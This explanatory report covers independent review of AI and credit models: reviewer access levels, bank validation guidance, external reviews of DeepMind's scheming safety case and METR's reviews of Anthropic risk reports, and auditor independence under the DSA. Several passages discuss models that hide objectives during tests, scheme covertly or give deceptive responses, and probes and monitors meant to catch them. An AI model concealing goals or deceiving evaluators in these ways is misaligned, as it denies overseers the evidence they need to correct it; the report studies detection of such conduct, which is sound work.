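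The hardest objection to answer is that a reviewer who examines every update and decides whether to release it is helping to run the system. If the reviewer rejects the May update, explains why and accepts a corrected version in June, a December review of the year's updates would partly assess the reviewer's own decisions. The maker may also learn to satisfy the reviewer's tests without making the agent safer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* raises a similar concern about automated judges that select updates, and proposes a separate clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way under a change control plan.

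Evidence can be collected continuously without being reviewed continuously. The maker can run the tests and decide on each update, while the reviewer returns at intervals to examine the test cases, the alarms and the decisions. They can agree in advance that events such as a failed test or a change of supplier will bring the next review forward. The reviewer would still need to ask about things that nobody thought to measure. For example, if hospitals have started to use the agent for children, every measure designed for adults could still look normal.

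## What a reviewer must be able to see

The records of the heart surgery agent's calls could show a reviewer that hospitals have started to use it for children, which sending it more test questions would not reveal. Access, meaning what a reviewer may see, query or test, therefore limits which claims a review can support.

### Five levels of access

With query access, a reviewer sends inputs to a system and sees only the outputs. A reviewer with access to the internal workings can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Training data and methods show how the developers built the model. Logs record what the system did in use, and internal documents and staff can show what the firm knew and decided. A reviewer may have any of these without the others. Bank examiners, for instance, often read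 documents and logs without querying a model.

The table applies the five levels to a bank's credit model.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Changing the postcode alters the score in fewer than 1 in 100 applications like those tested | The postcode never affects the score |
| Internal workings | The formula does not use the postcode | The training data recorded defaults correctly |
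| Training data and methods | No borrower in the test data was also in the training data | The model will be accurate for next year's applicants |
| Logs from use | Staff overrode the score in 6% of last year's applications | The applicants whom the bank rejected would have defaulted |
| Documents and staff | Managers read the validators' warning before they approved the model | The correction that staff describe works |

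A reviewer who can only query a model can rarely establish that it never does something. A credit model with 40 yes-or-no inputs can receive about 1.1 trillion different applications, and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 35 years. If the model is a short formula, a reviewer who can read it will see in a minute whether it uses the postcode. Reading the billions of weights in a large language model does not give a reviewer such a clear answer.

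*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case that rigorous audits require more than "black-box" access, which only lets auditors query a system. With "white-box" access, a full view of the system's internal workings, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, and so look for failures without relying on trial and error. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information about how developers built and tested the system.

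Later work has mostly examined how much access reviewers need to check each kind of claim. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries sometimes help more than seeing inside the model, and Brundage and colleagues based their assurance levels partly on access. Practice has also changed. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

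### When the vendor keeps the model closed

A bank or hospital that buys an AI system is responsible for the decisions it makes with the system, but may see less of it than an outside auditor would. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies advise a bank to examine the vendor's development data and the model's design and results, and to have its own staff or outsiders validate the product. They also advise the bank to document and justify any changes it makes to fit the product to its business.

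A bank can compare predicted with actual defaults without the vendor's help, and use the results to make an adjustment, called an "overlay", to the model's output. Suppose a bought model predicts a 4% default rate for both employees and the self-employed, but 5.4% of all borrowers default. The bank could multiply every prediction by 1.35. But if employees, who make up 80% of borrowers, default at 4% and the self-employed at 11%, the overlay would make the predictions for employees too high and still predict only about half the actual default rate for the self-employed. The bank can find this error in its own records, but those records don't show whether the vendor's training data included too few self-employed people. Knowing that would tell the bank whether to expect the same problem with other small groups.

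SR 26-2 does not specify what a bank should write into its contract with a vendor. A bank with enough bargaining power could ask for a test copy of the model, the vendor's own validation results, the sources and dates of the training data, logs that its validators can read, and permission to share all of this with examiners. If the vendor refuses to show the model to customers, the two sides could agree on an outside reviewer who inspects it in confidence and reports the conclusions to the bank.

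A contract cannot make a vendor disclose information it does not have. A company that builds a payslip reader on another firm's language model may know no more about that model's training than the bank does. Damages for breach of contract also come too late to help a borrower the bank has already turned down.

A hospital has similar options but often less bargaining power. It can test a scan-reading program on its own past cases before using it on patients. But the program may do unusually well on this test if the vendor trained it on scans from the same hospital, so the hospital needs the vendor to provide at least a list of the training sites. This is a modest request that is hard to refuse on grounds of secrecy.

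### Can tests of behaviour show that something is absent?

A safety claim may be that a model lacks a certain property, such as a hidden objective (a goal that its developers did not intend and that it does not reveal in tests). Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of behavioural testing can establish such a claim. A model that conceals the property whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model without it.

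Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model is sound when the test is more likely to catch a problem. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden objective would fail the tests 90% of the time, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 0.5%. If it would fail only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 4.5%. If it would never fail, the estimate stays at 5%, however many tests the reviewer runs.

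Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments implicitly assume with the access that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. In their ratings, green means evaluators had enough access, amber means a careful access arrangement could close the gap, and red means nobody yet provides the necessary access at scale.

The argument centres on seven cases, each rated red, amber or green. California's SB-53, a law on frontier AI, was rated red. Singapore's AI Verify testing framework was rated partly green because it breaks principles down into claims that tests can measure. The other five were rated amber: Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models; South Korea's AI Basic Act; India's AI Governance Guidelines; the Council of Europe's AI convention; and a 2019 recommendation from the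 OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

The EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but it sets no standard for how faithfully an explanation must reflect the way the system produced that output. A coloured map of the areas of a scan that seem to have influenced a program's reading might satisfy the Act's wording without showing what the program relied on.

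The ratings are less well supported than the reasoning behind them. The paper lists the same two kinds of evidence (behaviour and documents) for the California law and for Article 55, yet rates one red and the other amber. The difference appears to come from a judgement that California's claims about catastrophic capabilities need evidence from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the ratings are partly normative, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal texts. They also left out one-off arrangements, and METR's access at Anthropic came later.

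Advocates of giving reviewers access to a model's internals cite two results. In a blind exercise, teams with tools for interpreting a model's internal workings did better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data, but the comparison does not separate the value of the tools from that of the data. In the other study, linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. However, if 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 9% of flagged responses would actually be deceptive.

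Seth and Sankarapu agree that good behavioural tests, set out in a proper safety case, are enough for claims about bias, robustness or the presence of an ability. Critics can argue that the same should hold for hidden objectives, since such tests are enough in aviation and medicine. Seth and Sankarapu reject that comparison because engineers know much more about how aircraft fail than about how AI models fail. Most reviews in regulated sectors concern claims like bias and robustness, so the paper gives little reason to distrust a well-designed test of a credit model.

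Another objection is that methods for reading a model's internal workings are immature, and that regulators would replace one kind of weak evidence with another that looks more scientific. Seth and Sankarapu consider the risk of this replacement the strongest objection. In response, they propose a voluntary pilot that combines three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They say that if outsiders cannot reproduce the results, governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims.

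In the pilot, the reviewer would repeat the developer's analyses in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that lets the reviewer test a model without being able to copy it. Someone other than the developer would set the minimum scores in advance, and the reviewer would publish the outcome even if the analyses failed. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full tests are not yet feasible for models with more than 405 billion parameters, which are the models that worry them most.

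A further objection is that firms can limit the harm a system could do, whatever its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such controls address a different question from evidence about the model itself. That is true, but a regulated firm often needs to know whether the harm is limited. If a bank's payment software refuses to postpone any payment a third time, the reviewer can test the software without needing to know why the agent might ask for a third postponement.

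### A review from published documents

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that addressed "scheming", which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one of these.

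*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six people examined the safety case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They worked from published documents. Their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification of the main claim at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Two of them then checked its logic, each taking one branch of the argument before criticising the other's work. The team made its own list of ways the model's use could lead to severe harm and compared it with DeepMind's reasoning. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the evidence does not justify using the system.

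Many of the defects the reviewers found were in the definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively working to improve, but it did not explain what would make it invalid.

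The team also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold. Both events were accidents, so they are weaker evidence about covert sabotage.

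Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. A reviewer of the Disease X program would similarly distinguish between patients in the study and patients in a clinic.

The reviewers advise others to form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, so that the developer's view does not influence theirs. They also recommend asking early for a description of the system, its surroundings and the decision the safety case is meant to support. They spent much of their time reconstructing missing material. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back and requested that material.

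The reviewers could identify a vague definition or a doubtful premise from published documents, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had failed to analyse the hazards or had just not published the analysis. They also judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy, although it was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had written it only as research.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

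METR had access to unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Anthropic's models in March 2026. It read five passages that the company had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that automates research, did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk was very low.

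Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. It gave roughly three reasons: the models had limited ability to act covertly, severe misalignment was unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

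Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore little reason to expect that the risk from more capable models would also be low.

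The internal version also contained examples that the public one left out. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have reached METR's overall conclusion while trusting the wrong part of the argument.

METR then received much wider access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public report said that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it conveyed more certainty than the company had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic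 risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Wider access for the reviewer did not give the public more evidence. In October the company could veto METR's review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that in November the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which depended on the removed material.

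### Trade secrets, security and privacy

The company said the November redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable reason to keep a training method from competitors, but a weak reason to keep it from a reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers disclose that confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

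When evidence has to stay secret, the public has to trust the reviewer's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Bank examiners' findings are confidential too, but examiners can compare many banks and have legal powers to demand records, whereas METR sees only what the company agrees to show it. METR marks the conclusions that depend on secret evidence, so readers can at least see where they are relying on trust.

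Security is a better reason to limit how a reviewer gets access than to refuse it. If a reviewer takes away a copy of a model's weights, thieves could steal them from one more place. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and spent its credits. It also reported that others probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

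Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the firm's premises. The six METR employees at Anthropic use its equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But a firm may then be able to see which files a reviewer opens, so staff who want to raise a concern need a private way to do so.

Privacy matters most for logs, which may describe a patient's illness or a borrower's debts. A firm could remove names, let the reviewer read a random sample on site, or run the reviewer's analysis itself and return only the totals. Totals are enough to check how often the heart surgery agent booked an urgent appointment, but not whether it understood what a particular patient said. The reviewer and the firm also need to agree which details to remove. If the hospital deleted every patient's age, the reviewer might not learn that some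 were children.

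## Independence inside an organisation

A bank's own validators can usually read customer records with the names left in, and can ask a developer about an odd result the same afternoon. They have this access because they work for the bank, which also decides their pay, their budget and often their next job. Independence means freedom from ties of work, authority or money that could bias a reviewer's judgement. An employee can be free of some of these ties but not others.

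### Work, authority and money

Software engineers have long used a second team to check critical systems, and they distinguish three kinds of independence that team may have. The definitions in the table follow standard 1012, which covers the checking of software, from the engineers' professional body IEEE (2004). The last two columns apply them to the credit model.

| Independence | What it requires | The bank's validators | The bank's internal auditors |
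|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reviewers did not build the system, and they form their own view of the problem | Usually strong, though they may share data and software with the developers | Strong, because they neither built nor validated the model |
| Managerial | Reviewers answer to different managers, choose what to test and report without the developers' approval | Fairly strong if they report to the chief risk officer | Stronger, because they report to the board |
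| Financial | Someone outside the development organisation controls the budget for the review | Weak | Weak, although the board can protect their budget |

Employees can have a good deal of technical and managerial independence but little financial independence. A bank, for example, pays its validators and auditors out of the same revenue that the models they review are supposed to increase.

IEEE treats each kind of independence as a matter of degree. In its "classical" arrangement, a separate organisation has rigorous independence of all three kinds, and IEEE recommends this for software whose failure could cost lives. If a developer checks its own work with staff from outside the project, all three kinds are only conditional. The current edition of the standard (IEEE, 2025) sets different requirements for different "integrity levels", which reflect how serious a failure would be.

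Tight budgets harm validation most when a deadline is close. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommend more checking when developers make large changes under critical deadlines, but warn that deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut it instead. A validation team that has lost half its budget may still be free to report its conclusions but have time to examine only a few models.

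Rules can protect the heads of internal audit and risk management from pressure by the business units they check. The 2023 edition of the OCC's heightened standards, which covered national banks with at least $50 billion in assets, gave the board's audit committee the final decision on the appointment, removal and pay of the head of internal audit. The board or its risk committee had the same power over the chief risk executive, and no front-line executive could oversee either function. But a validator three levels below the chief risk executive still depends on an ordinary manager for a good annual review.

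### What effective challenge requires

Independence is of little use if the reviewer cannot find faults or get them fixed, so the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies describe effective challenge as also requiring expertise and standing within the organisation.

Suppose a credit model has a serious fault, and a validator has an 80% chance of finding it, a 90% chance of reporting it frankly once found, and a 50% chance of then getting the developers to correct it. The chance that validation leads to a correction is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. Enough expertise to be certain of finding the fault would raise this only to 45%, while enough standing to ensure the developers correct it once it is reported would raise it to 72%.

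Expertise includes knowledge of the business. A good statistician who knew little about lending might accept a model trained on data from a payment holiday, when borrowers could hardly default. Standing is harder to judge from a job title. In its older guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve suggested looking for cases where validation had led a bank to change a model or how it used one. This is a sensible test, although a validator with no such cases may just have reviewed good models. Under the OCC's heightened standards, risk managers should tell the board if their assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's.

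### Rigour or structure

According to SR 11-7, validation involved "a degree of independence from model development and use". Validators would generally have no responsibility for the model and no stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to use pay to encourage honest validation, and to give validators explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems.

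Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on rigour "rather than on organizational structure". The agencies still mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest, but they no longer mention validators' pay, explicit authority or lack of a stake in the outcome.

The change is smaller than the quoted phrase suggests, because SR 11-7 already treated separate reporting lines as a way to support independence and advised judging independence by actions and outcomes.

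The best argument for the new wording is that an organisation chart is poor evidence of a good review. A separate department can fill in a template for every model and find nothing. People who understand a new kind of model are also scarce. At a bank with eight modellers, the only person able to criticise a neural network may work on the developer's team. If that colleague has a 90% chance of finding a serious fault and a 70% chance of reporting it, the bank will learn of 63% of such faults. A separate validator with a 50% chance of finding the fault and a 95% chance of reporting it would bring that down to about 48%.

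The best argument against it is that outsiders can see structure much more easily than rigour. An examiner can find out in minutes whether validators report to the head of lending, but may need days to judge whether they worked thoroughly. A poor review may go unnoticed until borrowers default years later. Rigour also depends partly on structure, because a reviewer who would embarrass a manager by finding a fault may not look very hard. If this pressure cut the colleague's chance of reporting a fault from 70% to 50%, the bank would hear about only 45% of faults, slightly fewer than with the separate validator.

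*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion article on the new guidance, notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. It argues that such controls existed on paper but were not designed to challenge anyone. Enron is a fair example, but WorldCom is a weaker one because its internal auditors uncovered the company's accounting fraud in 2002. The chief financial officer, who was behind the fraud and oversaw their department, had asked them to postpone the work. The head of internal audit went to the board's audit committee instead.

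The agencies could have given banks more freedom over structure and still kept the passage about validators having no stake in the result, because even a bank with eight modellers can avoid paying one of them to approve another's model.

### Internal audit

The standards of the IIA, the internal auditors' professional body, also rely on auditors having access to the board, as WorldCom's auditors did. The head of internal audit must confirm the function's independence to the board at least once a year, and an outside assessor must review the function at least every five years. The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months.

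Internal auditors have good reason not to repeat the validation. They would mostly find the same faults, at twice the cost, and nobody would ask whether the validators had chosen the right tests. They would also have to assess their own work at the next audit. Suppose the validators reviewed 40 models last year and rated none seriously faulty. An internal auditor can ask, without rebuilding any models, how many hours each review took and whether anyone softened a rating after the lending business complained.

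SR 11-7 also asked internal auditors to assess whether validators had the right incentives to find and report faults. The agencies left this out in 2026 and describe a role for internal audit only where a bank includes it in its model risk management.

The OCC's November 2026 framework includes internal audit in its assurance pillar but sets no fixed degree of independence. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the independence of its model risk work to the possible consequences of a use, how fast the system changes, how much its answers vary, and how far it relies on outside suppliers.

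Xiao (2026) reported in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that supervisors may also come to rely more on internal auditors, and that risk managers warned this could compromise independence.

### More separation for greater risk

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, accepts three ways of separating validators from developers when a bank uses its own models to calculate its capital requirements. The two groups may work in separate units under different senior managers, in separate units under the same senior manager, or as different staff within one unit. The last option is for smaller and less complex banks.

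If a bank's model developers and validators report to different senior managers, a serious dispute about a model has to go to the top of the bank. If one senior manager oversees both units, the person who wants the model approved may also decide whether the validators' objection counts. Developers and validators who work in a single unit may also share a budget and a deadline.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, such as an automatic shutdown for a chemical reactor. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and the higher the level, the more independent the people who assess the system's safety must be. The failure rates in the table apply to systems that rarely have to act.

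| Level | Permitted failures when the system is needed | Assessor for a familiar design | Assessor for a novel or complex design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

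An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources, so only this level clearly provides financial independence. A large company may be able to meet this standard with its own staff, if those staff have their own management and resources.

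The European Central Bank's approach bases the reviewer's independence largely on the bank, while IEC 61508 bases it on what could go wrong with a particular system. For AI, the system is probably the better guide. A small bank's agent that can move money needs a more independent reviewer than a large bank's tool for summarising meetings. The allowance for novelty in IEC 61508 is also worth copying, since few firms have long experience with AI agents.

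### Internal audit at frontier AI developers

Many developers of frontier AI let outsiders test particular models, but Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone provides assurance about these companies' controls as a whole. They proposed internal audit as a way to provide it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for such assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not specify who does the work.

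The proposal divides the possible scope into three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | Suitable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful outputs | Quickly | High | Every three to six months where risks are high |
| System | Protection of model weights, access to unreleased models, monitoring, response to incidents | Less quickly | Medium | Yearly for stable controls, continuous where automation allows |
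| Governance | Board oversight, release decisions, routes for raising concerns | Slowly | Low | Yearly |

An audit at one level can miss failures at another. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, so an auditor who looked only at governance might have been satisfied. But the company failed to patch a known flaw, which attackers exploited in 2017.

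Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees can examine the most sensitive material without taking it outside the company's security systems, and the specialists add skills and credibility. A company can also change the arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024, when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one. Recruitment could be difficult because the people who best understand a developer's safety tests are often those who designed them. They would need a cooling-off period before auditing their own work.

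The IIA's standards call for auditors to reassess an organisation's risks at least once a year, which may be too slow for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. An auditor who examined one model a year would miss about two releases in three. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or about 40–50% of the time between releases, and gives only limited assurance.

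The proposal sorts the information auditors need into four types: structural (such as organisation charts and policies), procedural (how controls are supposed to work), operational (what staff do in practice) and technical (including weights, logs and test results). Without interviews and incident records, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether staff follow it. The company can also give limited technical access. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluator Apollo Research time-limited access to the written reasoning of two models. If auditors cannot see the technical evidence they need, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only limited assurance.

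The proposal's ratings of cost and independence are based on judgement and experience in other industries, so an AI developer would have to find out for itself how well they hold. Reporting to the board may also protect auditors less than it does at a bank. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, an earlier advocate of internal audit at AI developers, on how hard it is to preserve real independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies. If the founders choose the board, auditors who report to it may still be reporting to the people who want to launch the model.

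### A bonus for launching on time

Gomez and colleagues list several conditions for the independence of in-house auditors, including insulation from incentives tied to developing or deploying models. A validator at a bank may not have that protection. Suppose a validator will receive a $30,000 bonus if a new credit model launches by 1 October. The validator did not build the model, reports to the chief risk officer and chooses which tests to run. In September, those tests show that the model underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers. If the validator rates the fault "serious", the launch will slip to January and the validator will lose the bonus. If the rating is "moderate", the launch can go ahead and the developers will promise to fix the fault later.

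The validator has technical and managerial independence but not financial independence. Effective challenge requires expertise, standing and objectivity, and the bonus threatens only the validator's objectivity. It could affect the result even if the validator is honest, because the line between "serious" and "moderate" is a matter of judgement.

An organisation chart would not show whether a validator receives a bonus that gives them a stake in whether the model passes. The validator could receive one even while working in a separate unit under a different senior manager, which is the strictest of the European Central Bank's options. The board's approval of the chief risk executive's pay would not cover the validator's bonus. A bank that followed SR 11-7 would have avoided the bonus because of the stake it creates. Under SR 26-2, an examiner could describe the bonus as a misaligned incentive,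 but could not criticise the bank for that alone.

No employer can remove every financial tie, but some are much weaker than others. Suppose the delay would cost the bank $2 million in profit, and the bank shares 1% of its profit equally among 10,000 employees. The validator would lose $2 through profit-sharing, compared with $30,000 through the launch bonus.

Paying validators for each fault they find would create the opposite bias, and developers would receive long lists of trivial faults. The bank could instead reward validators when few serious problems emerge later in the models they passed. However, it might have to wait years for the results, and validators with easy models would have an advantage. For a quicker check, the bank could ask a second validator, who has no bonus at stake and doesn't know the launch date, to rate a sample of the same faults. If the original ratings were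 consistently milder, the bank would have good reason to suspect that the bonus had influenced them.

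## Independence rules for outside auditors

An outside auditor won't lose a launch bonus if a bank's credit model fails its tests, but the audit firm might own shares in the bank, hope to sell it advice, or fear being replaced next year. Independence rules prohibit some of these ties and limit how long others can last.

### Five threats and their remedies

The international ethics code for accountants divides the threats to an auditor's judgement into five kinds. The examples in the table concern a firm that audits a bank's credit model.

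| Threat | Example | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The firm owns shares in the bank, or earns more if the model passes | Bans on financial ties and on fees tied to results |
| Self-review | The firm assesses a test that it designed | A ban on consulting for the client, or a waiting period afterwards |
| Advocacy | The firm defends the model in the bank's dispute with a regulator | A ban on representing the client |
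| Familiarity | The same person has audited the bank for twelve years, or used to run its validation team | Rotation, and waiting periods for people who change sides |
| Intimidation | The bank hints that it will replace the firm if it reports a serious fault | Appointment by the board, and public reasons for replacing an auditor |

Some remedies have drawbacks. Rotating auditors reduces their familiarity with the client's staff, but each new auditor has to learn the business. If that takes two years, a bank that changes auditors every five years will spend 40% of the time with one who is still learning. Changing every ten years would halve that share but give the auditor longer to become friendly with the staff.

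### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines used each month by at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of its population. These include Facebook, TikTok and AliExpress. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

Each of these companies must pay for an outside audit at least once a year. Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires auditors to be independent and free of conflicts of interest. In particular, an audit firm:

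- must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it;
- must not have carried out the company's DSA audits for more than 10 consecutive years;
- must not accept a fee that depends on the result.

The firm also needs technical competence, experience of risk management, and proven objectivity and professional ethics.

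The ban on later services is meant to stop a firm from going easy on a platform in the hope of winning a consulting contract. Because the audits are annual, a firm that keeps auditing a platform can never sell it related advice. The ten-year limit matters less for now because the first audits covered a period that began in 2023, so the limit cannot force any firm out before 2033.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Its introductory text interprets "related" services broadly, to include training, software maintenance, advice on internal controls and even a single test of a platform's content moderation. It explicitly allows the firm that audits the platform's accounts to do the DSA audit too. A firm could therefore earn, for example, €1 million from the DSA audit and €20 million from the financial audit, which would give it a strong reason not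 to upset the client. Many of the first auditors already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

Several firms may share an audit. Together they must have the necessary expertise, but each firm, including any subcontractor, must meet the independence conditions on its own. A platform therefore can't bring a conflicted adviser into the audit as an independent firm's subcontractor.

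No public body licenses the auditors. The platform checks that a firm meets the conditions before hiring it, although the platform may benefit from a lenient check.

### What DSA auditors can see and conclude

DSA auditors have a legal right to much of the access that METR had to negotiate with Anthropic. Before the audit starts, the platform must describe its internal controls, its algorithmic systems and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. During the audit, it must provide any necessary data, including personal data, and give the auditors access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. It must also help them get information from contractors, such as content moderation companies. The platform may not influence the auditors' methods, samples or conclusions.

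Auditors must test the platform's internal controls for every obligation. They must test the algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider such tests necessary. When they rely on a sample, they must justify its size and take account of personalisation and of groups such as children. For example, a thousand video recommendations to adults would reveal little about what the system shows to teenagers.

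For each obligation, auditors reach one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" also means that it complied, but the auditors comment on its benchmarks or recommend improvements that do not affect the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose auditors assess 80 obligations and a platform has a 94% chance of complying with each, independently of the others. Its chance of avoiding a negative opinion would be 0.94⁸⁰, or about 0.7%. Readers therefore cannot tell from a negative opinion alone whether a platform missed one reporting deadline or ignored the risks to children.

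If the opinion is not positive, the auditors must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that sets out what it will do or justifies not following the recommendations. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the platform must publish the audit report within three months after the audit is completed but may leave confidential information out of the public version.

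### Results of the first three rounds

In 2024, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about 18 of the 19 audited services, all except Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, auditors gave negative overall opinions on 19 of the 21 services with published reports. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

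The conclusions on individual obligations were much milder. The figures come from KPMG, which itself audits platforms.

| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact describes the change as a measurable improvement in compliance. That is one possible explanation, but the 2025 figures also include platforms that were not in the first round, and X (formerly Twitter) had replaced a critical auditor. The shares in each year add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out obligations on which auditors gave no conclusion. If auditors decline to judge an obligation they would have rated negative, the negative share falls even if the platform changes nothing.

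"Negative" also covers different degrees of failure. The legend in Google (2025), an audit report on Google's app store, distinguishes non-compliance from partial compliance and marks the partial failures that the company has already corrected.

An auditor can reach an unwelcome conclusion about the platform that pays it, and repeat that conclusion the next year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes early results from the third round of reports, some of which had not been published by 1 December 2026. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push users towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

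### Whose criteria?

Auditors with no financial ties to a platform can still depend on it for the standard they apply. Under the delegated regulation, they define the audit criteria "on the basis of" information that includes the platform's own benchmarks. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the final text removed any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own, a change that many platforms and audit firms, including Deloitte, had recommended.

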